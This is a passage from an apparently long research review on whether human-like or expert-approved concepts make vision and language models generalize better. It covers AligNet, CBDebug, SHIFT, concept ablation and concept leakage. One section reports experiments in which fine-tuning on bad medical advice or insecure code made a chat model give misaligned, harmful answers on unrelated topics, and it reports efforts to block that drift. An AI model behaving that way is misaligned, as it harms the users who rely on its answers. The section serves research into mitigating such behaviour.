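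Average scores were weak predictors of which models would resist attack. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behavior explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and was not significantly related to accuracy under stronger ones. Performance on the engineering tasks explained up to 27%, so how well a model handled difficult images predicted its robustness better than its resemblance to people did.

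Correlations varied widely between benchmarks. Many of the behavioral benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under medium and strong attacks. The six with the strongest positive correlations all concerned texture, either by measuring whether a model prefers shape to texture or by comparing the model's responses to textured images with the brain's. Hoak and colleagues calculated 318 correlations (106 benchmarks at three strengths of attack), so some would be strong by chance, but chance probably wouldn't produce six on the same subject. Adversarial training is a more likely problem, because earlier studies had found that it increases shape bias. If some of the 118 models had gone through it, the texture benchmarks may mainly have identified those models, which their developers could already do without a benchmark.

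To remove the influence of ordinary accuracy, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, calculated how far each of 70 ImageNet models' out-of-distribution accuracy exceeded what its in-distribution accuracy predicted. They then compared this excess with the model's similarity to human brain scans. Models that did better than expected when textures changed were more similar to the early visual areas of the brain, which process simple features such as edges. For the later areas, which are more involved in object recognition, the relationship appeared only when participants had viewed artificial images. Similarity to the brain can therefore be related to robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, but this depends on the type of shift, the brain area and the images viewed.

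### Training a model to resemble people

In all these comparisons, researchers took models as they found them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, instead increased models' resemblance to people and measured what else changed. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

- A large network called SigLIP, which learned from captioned images, serves as the teacher. The researchers fit a linear transformation to its representations so that it predicts which of three objects people will choose as the odd one out. This raises its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the ceiling is about 66.7% because people disagree with each other.
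- The adjusted teacher judges ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs.
- Other networks, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The teacher gives a probability for each choice. If s_ij is the similarity it assigns to images i and j, then

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)].

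With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The students learn all three probabilities, so they also learn which comparisons people find hard.

AligNet raised the students' accuracy after seeing one example per category in 32 of 40 cases. Every student also improved on BREEDS, a set of benchmarks where a model might learn "dog" from dalmatians and then have to recognize poodles. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points and by as much as 9.5.

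The gains were smaller on corrupted images (1.8 points on average) and on artistic renditions (1.4 points), and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that their method doesn't help when corruption or an artistic style causes the mistake. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. For SigLIP2, a stronger successor to SigLIP, the method had a negligible or harmful effect on the ImageNet variants, although it still helped in most of the BREEDS and few-shot tests.

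Human judgments accounted for only part of the improvement. The students also learned from a powerful teacher, which could have helped them whether or not it resembled people. To separate the two effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the process without adjusting the teacher to human choices. This version produced most of the gain in one-example learning. Adding the human judgments improved results slightly more, in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers skipped the teacher and trained two networks directly on people's choices, one-example accuracy on ImageNet was almost always lower than before that training.

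This is the best evidence that human-like representations cause better generalization, because the two versions differ only in the human judgments. The effect appears real but small, and the comparison concerns learning from few examples. The evidence that human judgments contributed to robustness under distribution shift is less direct. Some students outperformed their teacher on one of the BREEDS benchmarks, which Muttenthaler and colleagues take as a hint that the human judgments matter more there.

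### Do robust models categorize images as people do?

If human-like vision and robustness were closely linked, models that resist adversarial attacks should also categorize unfamiliar images much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They showed four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers controversial stimuli, which are images built to make two models disagree.

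To make one, they chose two classifiers and two categories, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. An algorithm then adjusted the inputs to an image generator to minimize

L = −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to the categories. L is close to zero only when each classifier is almost certain of a different answer. The generator kept the images roughly object-like, so people could usually make something of them. The researchers produced 1,008 images in this way. Sixty people then each looked at 168 of them and chose between the two categories, giving ten judgments per image.

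Each classifier matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images built to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

However, the four scores had to average exactly 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image and the person had to side with one of them. The informative result is that no classifier stood out. If one of them had placed the boundary between categories where people do, it could have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower.

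Other results give a fairer idea of how much robust models resemble people. On images built to make two of the other models disagree, the four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested another 17 robust models that were not used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, resistance to attack was not significantly related to agreement with people, although a sample that small would miss any correlation weaker than about 0.5.

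The study tested only robust models, so it doesn't show whether they are more human-like than ordinary ones. In earlier work with simpler images, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training may therefore bring a model closer to people while leaving a large gap. The gap may remain because the training requires a model's answer to stay the same when each pixel changes by up to 4/255 of its range, which is too little for people to notice, but doesn't specify where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should be in images very unlike any training photograph.

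### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from treating robustness as one property. A preference for shape should help with sketches, which lack the usual textures, but there is no obvious reason for it to help with blur. Learning that dalmatians and poodles belong together should help on BREEDS but do little for grainy images. The results broadly follow this pattern. Shape and texture measures correlated with accuracy on sketches and resistance to adversarial attacks, while AligNet, which teaches broad categories, helped most with new subtypes and difficult photographs.

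Which models most resemble people also depends on how severely the test images are distorted. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the mistakes of models and people on distorted photographs, grouping the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy. Under mild distortions, older convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortions, the transformers made the more human-like mistakes. Models trained with language ranked high in both cases, but none came close to the agreement between two people.

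A model can also score well on resemblance to people after only a superficial adjustment. A linear transformation alone sharply raised SigLIP's agreement with people. Avitan and Golan (2025) question whether such a good fit shows that a model represents objects as people do, since quite different models, once transformed, may fit the same human judgments.

Finally, an existing model's resemblance to people partly reflects its training data, which may be what makes it robust. Training a model to resemble people may therefore not have the same effect. When AligNet did this, the student models' agreement with people about very different objects rose from 35–57% to 66–69%, above the 62% agreement between one person and the majority of the others. Their average gain across the ImageNet variants was 2.6 points. Gavrikov and Keuper also cite an experiment in which a new training method increased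 a model's shape bias without making it more resistant to corrupted images.

### From the public to experts

These studies asked people without special training about everyday objects, so they are indirect evidence about expert concepts. Someone who has never studied radiology would probably judge two chest X-rays alike because the patients are a similar size, and might not notice the pale patch that matters for the diagnosis. A model that closely matched such judgments could still rely on marks left by a hospital's scanner.

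Resemblance also seems to predict best on images like those used to measure it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured it on photographs of natural objects, where it explained about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. X-rays and tissue slides differ from everyday photographs at least as much as pictures of clothing do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also note that human representations may not help at all in fields where people perform poorly, such as drug design.

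Medical diagnosis usually depends on small differences between images of the same kind, and training on the public's judgments changed models least on these differences. AligNet made models much better at matching people's judgments about very different objects, but improved them less on objects in the same category. For similarity ratings within fruits, furniture and vegetables, Muttenthaler and colleagues saw no apparent difference between models trained with and without the human judgments. They suspect that the training data contained too few such objects.

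Most of these measures also capture what a model encodes rather than what it relies on. Shape bias is an exception, because its test presents two conflicting cues and records which one determines the model's answer. A medical version could combine a real finding from one hospital with scanner marks from another and record which one the model follows. Radiologists would have to choose the findings, because they can't be drawn from the public's judgments.

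## Does removing concepts that people reject improve generalization?

Editing a model is a more direct way to test whether its concepts cause its errors. A person reviews the model's concepts and removes those that shouldn't matter, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. If the model then does better on shifted data, its reliance on those concepts probably caused some of its errors.

Most of these experiments measure worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Waterbirds has four subgroups, because each of its two kinds of bird appears on both water and land. About 95% of the training birds are on the matching background, so a model that relies on the background can look accurate while misclassifying most waterbirds on land.

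### Removing concepts from a bottleneck

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, edited two kinds of CBM that need no concept labels. The post-hoc CBM uses text-based concepts, and PIP-Net uses groups of similar image patches. Six computer science graduate students flagged the concepts in each model that seemed irrelevant to the task. In further runs with the post-hoc CBM, the language model GPT-3.5 did the flagging instead.

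Their method, CBDebug, removes the flagged concepts and then uses them to retrain the model:

1. The original model scores every training photograph for the flagged concepts, such as "beach" or "forest". These scores stand in for a human label of the background.
2. Photographs with an unusual combination of background and answer get more weight in training.
3. An algorithm mixes pictures of flagged concepts into photographs with the usual combination. For example, it might add bamboo to a waterbird on water, keeping the label "waterbird".
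4. The model trains again on the reweighted and altered photographs.

To calculate the weights, Enouen and Galhotra make a copy of the data with the answers shuffled, which breaks any link between answer and background. A classifier then estimates the probability η that a given combination of answer and concept scores came from the shuffled copy. The weight is

u = η / (1 − η).

This estimates how many times more common the combination would be if answer and background were unrelated. In Waterbirds, 23.2% of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds and 74.1% have land backgrounds, so 17.2% would then show waterbirds on land. Only 56 photographs (1.2%) do, so their ideal weight is about 15. With one participant's flags, their average weight was 7.1, while waterbirds on water averaged 0.6. This reweighting raised the share of waterbirds shown on land from 5% to 39% and lowered the share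 of landbirds shown on land from 95% to 88%, which weakened the shortcut but didn't eliminate it.

The table gives results for the post-hoc CBM with GPT-3.5's flags. In MetaShift, the model distinguishes cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the surroundings are indoor or outdoor. In CelebA, the model predicts hair color, and the shortcut is gender. ISIC contains images of skin lesions with artifacts such as rulers and ink marks. It has too many subgroups for worst-group accuracy to be practical, so its column gives the AUC.

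| Version | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, worst group | ISIC, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 0.39 |
| Removal only | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 0.42 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 0.38 |
| Reweighting without altered photographs | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 0.53 |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 0.58 |

CBDebug's largest gain was 42.6 percentage points, on CelebA, although average accuracy there fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Reweighting alone did slightly better than full CBDebug on Waterbirds and CelebA but didn't improve on the original model on MetaShift. The differences between these two versions may be due to chance, because each figure averages only three training runs and the Waterbirds score for reweighting alone had a standard deviation of 15.8 points. Both versions clearly beat ordinary retraining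 on Waterbirds and CelebA, so most of the benefit there came from using the flags to rebalance the data.

Using the concepts the students flagged, CBDebug raised the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 51.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 89.3% on MetaShift. It raised PIP-Net's from 71.9% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 57.3% on MetaShift.

### Why removing a concept can fail

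Removal alone lowered the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on all three datasets that measured it. An invented example shows how this can happen even when the remaining concepts are good. Suppose a CBM gives each photograph the score

4 × (lake) + 1 × (webbed feet) − 2

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. It gets waterbirds on land and landbirds on lakes wrong. Without the lake concept, the highest possible score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the model calls every bird a landbird. Webbed feet would separate the two kinds perfectly, but the model learned its weights and its threshold when it could also use the lake.

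The CelebA result fits this pattern. The original model's strongest evidence for dark hair included "male face", "box" and "building". After concept removal, average accuracy was 19.9%. That is close to what a model would score by calling everyone blond, because about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond.

Retraining can correct the weights, but it can also bring the shortcut back through another concept. On MetaShift, the original model used "bookcase" as evidence for a cat. After that concept was removed and the model went through ordinary retraining, it used "bedroom", which is just as good a sign that the photograph was taken indoors. On Waterbirds, "water" and "bamboo" replaced the backgrounds that people had flagged. Participants saw only the concepts that the original model used, so they couldn't reject these replacements in advance.

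Information about the background can also remain in concepts that sound relevant, as in the earlier example of a "long beak" score that partly measured water. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) argues that a linear final layer makes this worse because the true relationship between concepts and answer is often not linear, and the layer compensates by using irrelevant but correlated concepts.

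A shortcut is also harder to separate from the concept it accompanies when the two are strongly correlated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested methods for finding known concepts in language models while varying the correlation between two concepts in the data. Probes did best by far, but their performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. Removal is therefore likely to be least precise when the training data make a model most likely to rely on the shortcut.

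### Removing features from a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran a similar experiment on text, using a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's activations into many rarely active features, which people then try to name. It approximates the activations x as

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b,

where each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero for any given text.

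Marks and colleagues trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero, and found 67 features with a substantial effect. They then read the passages that activated each of these features most strongly and checked which words the feature made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote language associated with women, and set them to zero. They call this method SHIFT.

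They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 rejected features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
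| 55 features chosen using gender labels removed | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removal alone worked much better here than in the post-hoc CBM, and retraining helped further, even though gender still predicted the answer perfectly in the training data. Retraining didn't bring the shortcut back, apparently because the 55 features carried most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use. The failure with neurons, the network's basic units, shows that the choice of unit matters. Marks and colleagues gave up judging neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them.

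The judgments weren't blind, because the researchers had planted gender as the shortcut and knew what to look for. They also didn't report what happens after removing 55 features at random. The comparison with gender labels partly fills this gap, since removing the features that people rejected gave equal profession accuracy and better worst-group accuracy than removing those with the largest measured effect on gender.

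Later work has repeated the removal but relied less on people. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model and found that removal also helped classifiers built on the larger Gemma-2-2B. They score each autoencoder by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

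By this measure, the original experiment scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. Scores with and without the language model's judgments correlated at 0.81 across autoencoders, so the judgments made little difference to which autoencoders did best.

*SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), turned the procedure into a standard test and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. The test is demanding because setting features to zero removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the features that represent it. *Aligned Training* (2026) used the test on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and found that the score depends on how the autoencoder was trained. These benchmark versions select features by their measured link to the shortcut, so they replicate the effect of removal but don't test the value of a person's judgment about which features to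 remove.

### Blocking a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to stop a language model from learning to use an unwanted concept in the first place. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. If a unit vector v represents the concept and h is the model's activations, the method replaces h during fine-tuning with

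h − (h · v)v,

which removes the part of the activations that points along v. The model can't reduce its training error by using that direction, so training has no direct reason to strengthen it. Developers then lift the block when they use the model.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) independently tested a version of this in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a small chat model on subtly bad medical advice, which made some of its answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. In another experiment, they fine-tuned it on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its answers on unrelated political topics to the right.

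| Method | Misaligned answers | Probability of a right-leaning answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | not reported | 0.336 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 0.473 |
| Direction blocked during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 0.459 |
| Direction removed only during use | 0.3% | 0.416 |
| Updates along the direction blocked | 0.5% | 0.397 |

Blocking the direction halved the rate of misaligned answers but removed only about a tenth of the political drift. The misalignment result rests on few cases, since 2.7% of 800 answers is about 22. Removing the direction during use reduced misalignment more, but the model then refused to answer 65 of the 800 questions. The last row shows Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, which leaves the model's existing use of the direction unchanged and removes only the part of each weight update that would increase that use. They argue that the original model may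 have legitimate uses for a concept that becomes a shortcut in the new data.

In these runs, the researchers took the direction from the largest shared pattern in the weight changes after ordinary fine-tuning. No person chose it, so the experiment tests the effect of blocking a direction, not human judgment about which direction to block. A third experiment used a larger model that learned to write insecure code. The researchers found a direction by comparing its misaligned and aligned answers, then blocked updates along that direction. Misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after a second. The researchers think the model found new directions for the same behavior, much as "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The model had also learned less of the coding task after one pass, which may explain part of the initial drop.

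People can also reject a concept before training begins. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in a language model's training data. A user picks the ones the model shouldn't learn. Developers can then filter out the relevant text, add an instruction during training that explains the unwanted behavior, steer the activations toward the concept during training so that the model has less need to learn it, or subtract the concept's score from the reward:

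new reward = reward − λ × (concept score).

Bhalla and colleagues tested these options by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model. The interventions generally made the traits much less common, although filtering was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer. The experiment measured how often the traits appeared, so it doesn't show whether the model became more accurate on unfamiliar questions.

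### What does human judgment add?

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) greatly improved robustness without identifying any concept inside the model. They trained an ordinary network on biased data, then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each subgroup. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

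This worked because the network had already learned to recognize the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on data in which every bird was on the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photographs but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The method is limited by what the network has already learned. In artificial images that paired a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, a network learned much less about the vehicle when the digit predicted the answer perfectly.

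These results are also evidence against using a probe to predict robustness. Last-layer retraining leaves a network's internal features unchanged, so a probe on those features would give the same score before and after retraining. Yet worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds differs by 18 points between the two networks.

This method still needs human judgment to choose which subgroups to balance. Someone has to know that the background is a shortcut and label it in the balancing dataset. With the post-hoc CBM, CBDebug also retrains only the last layer, but it gets its information about the background from flagged concepts instead of labels, which takes less work but is less precise.

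An algorithm can sometimes supply this information without a person. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) ranks a network's concepts by their effect on its errors and suppresses the top ones. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. However, suppressing a concept can remove useful information mixed in with it. Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with two automatic methods on PIP-Net. The better of the two reached 75.4% on Waterbirds, while CBDebug with the students' flags reached 79.4%. On the post-hoc CBM, GPT-3.5's flags worked about as well as the students'. The students often disagreed about the post-hoc CBM's concepts; their agreement averaged 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift.

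Human judgment matters more when the training data don't separate the shortcut from the intended concept. In Marks and colleagues' biographies, no training example separated gender from profession, so no balanced dataset could be built from them and someone had to say which concept was intended. Scarce data create a milder version of the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts. Methods that used explanations of the model's behavior generally beat those that didn't, such as last-layer retraining. The rare subgroups also had too few examples for the researchers to choose each method's settings reliably.

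People can use the same judgment to clean a dataset. In ISIC, colored calibration patches appear next to benign lesions, so a model can learn that a patch means "benign". *S²COPE* (2026) automatically generated concepts such as "orange circular marker", used them to filter out images with patches, and retrained the classifier. Before filtering, adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion made the classifier wrong 74.9% of the time. After retraining, the classifier was still wrong 59.9% of the time, even though the filter had caught 83.4% of the images with artifacts.

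### Approved concepts don't guarantee a robust model

SHIFT gives the clearest evidence that relying on a rejected concept can cause poor generalization, because the researchers changed only the features they had rejected and the worst group improved by more than 50 points. CBDebug's evidence is less direct, since it also reweights and alters the training data. A stronger test would repeat the procedure with randomly flagged concepts. In both studies, the researchers knew that the shortcut would fail in the test, so the results don't show how often the concepts people reject are harmful in ordinary data. The judgments also didn't require specialist knowledge.

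The CBDebug results also include a counterexample to scoring a model by its list of concepts. After removal alone, the post-hoc CBM used only concepts that the judge had approved, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 2.5%, compared with 25.8% for the unedited model. On CelebA, by contrast, after CBDebug the model's five strongest concepts for dark hair still included "granite", "mirror" and "house", yet its worst-group accuracy was almost six times the original model's.

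Even an accurate measure of reliance might not predict which unedited models are robust, because an edit can change reliance much more than it varies between models trained in the same way. On Waterbirds, CBDebug raised the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy by 32.5 points, while the standard deviation across three training runs of the unedited model was only 3.0 points. Background reliance could explain the whole gain from editing and still be of little help in choosing among the three original models.

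## What if the experts' concepts are incomplete or wrong?

Removing the concepts that people reject makes a model more robust only if people reject the right ones. In medicine, a cue missing from the experts' list may be a real sign of disease that nobody has named yet. A model that used it could score low on concept agreement and still be more accurate than one that matched the experts.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades miss

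Pierson and colleagues reported a likely case in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, using the same collection of knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grade misses. Researchers developed the grading system decades ago in white British populations.

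To find out, the researchers trained a network on X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain that each patient reported, on a scale from 0 to 100. The network also had to predict 19 radiologists' grades, which steered it toward medically meaningful features, but pain was its main target. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients by fitting

pain = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × (severity),

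where b is the pain gap that remains between patients with equal severity. They fitted this once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction:

| Severity measure | Remaining pain gap | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network did more than reweigh the known signs, because its prediction was as strongly related to pain after the researchers controlled for all 19 grades as before. When they sorted its predictions into five levels to match the radiologists' scale, the predictions matched the radiologists' grade on only 49% of knees, so the network would have scored poorly on agreement with the grade. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. Networks trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much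 of the gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The researchers couldn't say which features the network used, and it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) later showed how easily networks learn shortcuts from X-rays in the same collection. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, their models "predicted" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. In Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double-edged sword in medical research*, Hill says people tend to presume that such associations come from physiology. Neither article reports a test of the pain network, but the beer result means accuracy on this collection isn't enough to show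 that a network has found damage in the knee.

Pierson and colleagues had partly addressed this by training on four of the study's five recruitment sites and testing on the fifth. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap at the new site, compared with 7% for the grade. The network is therefore unlikely to rely on a shortcut specific to one site, but all five sites belonged to one study, and the researchers called for tests on independent populations. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) uses the network as its case study of an algorithm built to remedy health disparities, which it can do only if its predictions reflect something real in the knee.

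### Survival and the tissue around a tumor

Breast cancer provides a more independent test. Pathologists grade breast tumors by whether the cancer cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing. In 2011, Beck and colleagues used software to measure 6,642 features of tissue images, including features of the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. They used data from 248 Dutch patients to build a model that predicts survival, then tested it on 328 patients in Vancouver. The model's score was associated with survival in both groups, even after the researchers accounted for the usual clinical and molecular factors. Three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the model's features of the cancer cells were.

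In 2023, Amgad and colleagues built a score using data from a large American study and tested it on three other groups of patients. It predicted survival better than pathologists' grading did, largely because of stromal and immune features. These features have definitions, unlike whatever the pain network uses, so pathologists could add them to their list.

### When the list doesn't determine the answer

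In both cases, the concept list is incomplete, meaning that the image X contains information about the answer Y that the listed concepts C lack. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) > 0, where I is mutual information, the number of bits someone who already knows C can still learn about Y from X.

In the earlier example, four severity grades are equally common, and bone spurs appear only in grades 2 and 3. Suppose a second finding, not on the list, separates grade 0 from 1 and grade 2 from 3. The list then lacks one bit of information about the grade, and a model that uses only spurs predicts the right grade half the time. If information about the second finding can leak through some other channel, the model can be right every time.

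Experts often leave useful concepts off their lists. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues describe a model that used a "saber-sheath" trachea, a narrowed windpipe, to identify flare-ups of chronic lung disease. They say that most clinicians asked to list useful signs would mention over-inflated lungs but miss this one, although the medical literature describes it.

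Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how an incomplete concept list affects accuracy by giving bird classifiers only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A hybrid model, which added 500 unnamed numbers to the bottleneck, identified 73.3%.

### Can leakage be benign?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

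- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The leaked part R supplies the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack.
- Localization: what each concept contributes to the answer is stored in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept.

To encourage both, the training also penalizes the model's error on the answer when every concept is set to its true value. The hybrid trained this way responded well to corrections, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the strict model's (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939). For a typical species, 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights were on the same concepts as the strict model's, compared with about 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random seeds.

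Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the hybrid uses concepts much as the strict model does. The same result is also a problem for predicting robustness from concept agreement, because the two models look almost equally expert-like in their concept scores and largest weights, but the hybrid gets another 26 points of accuracy from numbers that nobody has named. Those numbers could describe the bird's shape or the background.

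The paper calls shortcuts a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. Its two conditions don't exclude shortcuts, because the conditions describe only the data at hand. Suppose a scanner mark accompanied the second knee finding in every training image. A model that leaked the mark would meet both conditions as well as one that leaked the finding. The first model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% at a hospital where the mark was unrelated to the finding, and to zero where the relationship reversed. The model that relied only on spurs would still be right half the time.

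Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied in October 2026 with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. This can happen when the rest of the model has adapted to the detector's mistakes. For example, suppose a detector misses spurs in images from one scanner, and the leaked part raises the predicted severity for that scanner to compensate. When a doctor adds the missed spur, the model in effect counts it twice.

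The researchers trained hybrids on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than before any corrections, which matters because a busy doctor would probably correct only a few. Adding a penalty of

max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

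reduced that share to 51.4%, with little change in accuracy. Harm was greater for lists that left out more of the relevant information.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that harmful corrections are a sign of shortcut learning, because the model may depend on fragile links between its concept scores and the leaked information. If so, a developer could check for harmful corrections before deployment. But the bird experiment involved no distribution shift, so it doesn't show whether the models with the most harmful corrections would lose the most accuracy on new data.

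### Using unlisted concepts without the shortcuts

In 2022, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that proved the error bound, proposed two ways to let a model learn unlisted concepts while discouraging shortcuts. They call the resulting models concept-credible models.

The first method trains a CBM, then trains a second network to predict the CBM's remaining error. If a shortcut is related only to the listed concepts, it doesn't help predict that error, so training doesn't push the second network to use it. The method fails when the shortcut correlates with unlisted concepts, because the shortcut then helps predict the error.

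The second method was designed to fix this. It combines the listed concepts with features from an ordinary network and adds a penalty proportional to

J = ‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²),

where θ_c is the weights on listed concepts and θₓ is the weights on everything else. A single weight of 1 costs 1 if it is on a listed concept and 2 if it is on another feature. The researchers make the penalty as strong as they can without significantly reducing accuracy on familiar data, so the model should use unlisted features only where it needs them.

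They tested both methods on bird photographs with added graininess that was linked to the listed concepts in training, and so to the species:

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image features, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| First method | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Second method | 76.0% | 75.2% |

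Both methods matched the ordinary network's accuracy when the shortcut was present and kept that accuracy when it was gone. But the hybrid version of KnoBo, which had a side path but no such penalty, did little better than a linear probe when confounders reversed.

The researchers prove the second method's guarantee for linear models, assuming that the shortcut adds nothing to the prediction once the listed concepts are known. This assumption failed in their X-ray experiment, where the task was to detect fluid in the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. All the models did much worse when the link between sex and diagnosis reversed, although the second method still did best. If a shortcut improves accuracy beyond what the listed concepts allow, the method cannot distinguish it from a missing concept. The researchers therefore want experts to examine whatever the model has added.

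### Experts who disagree

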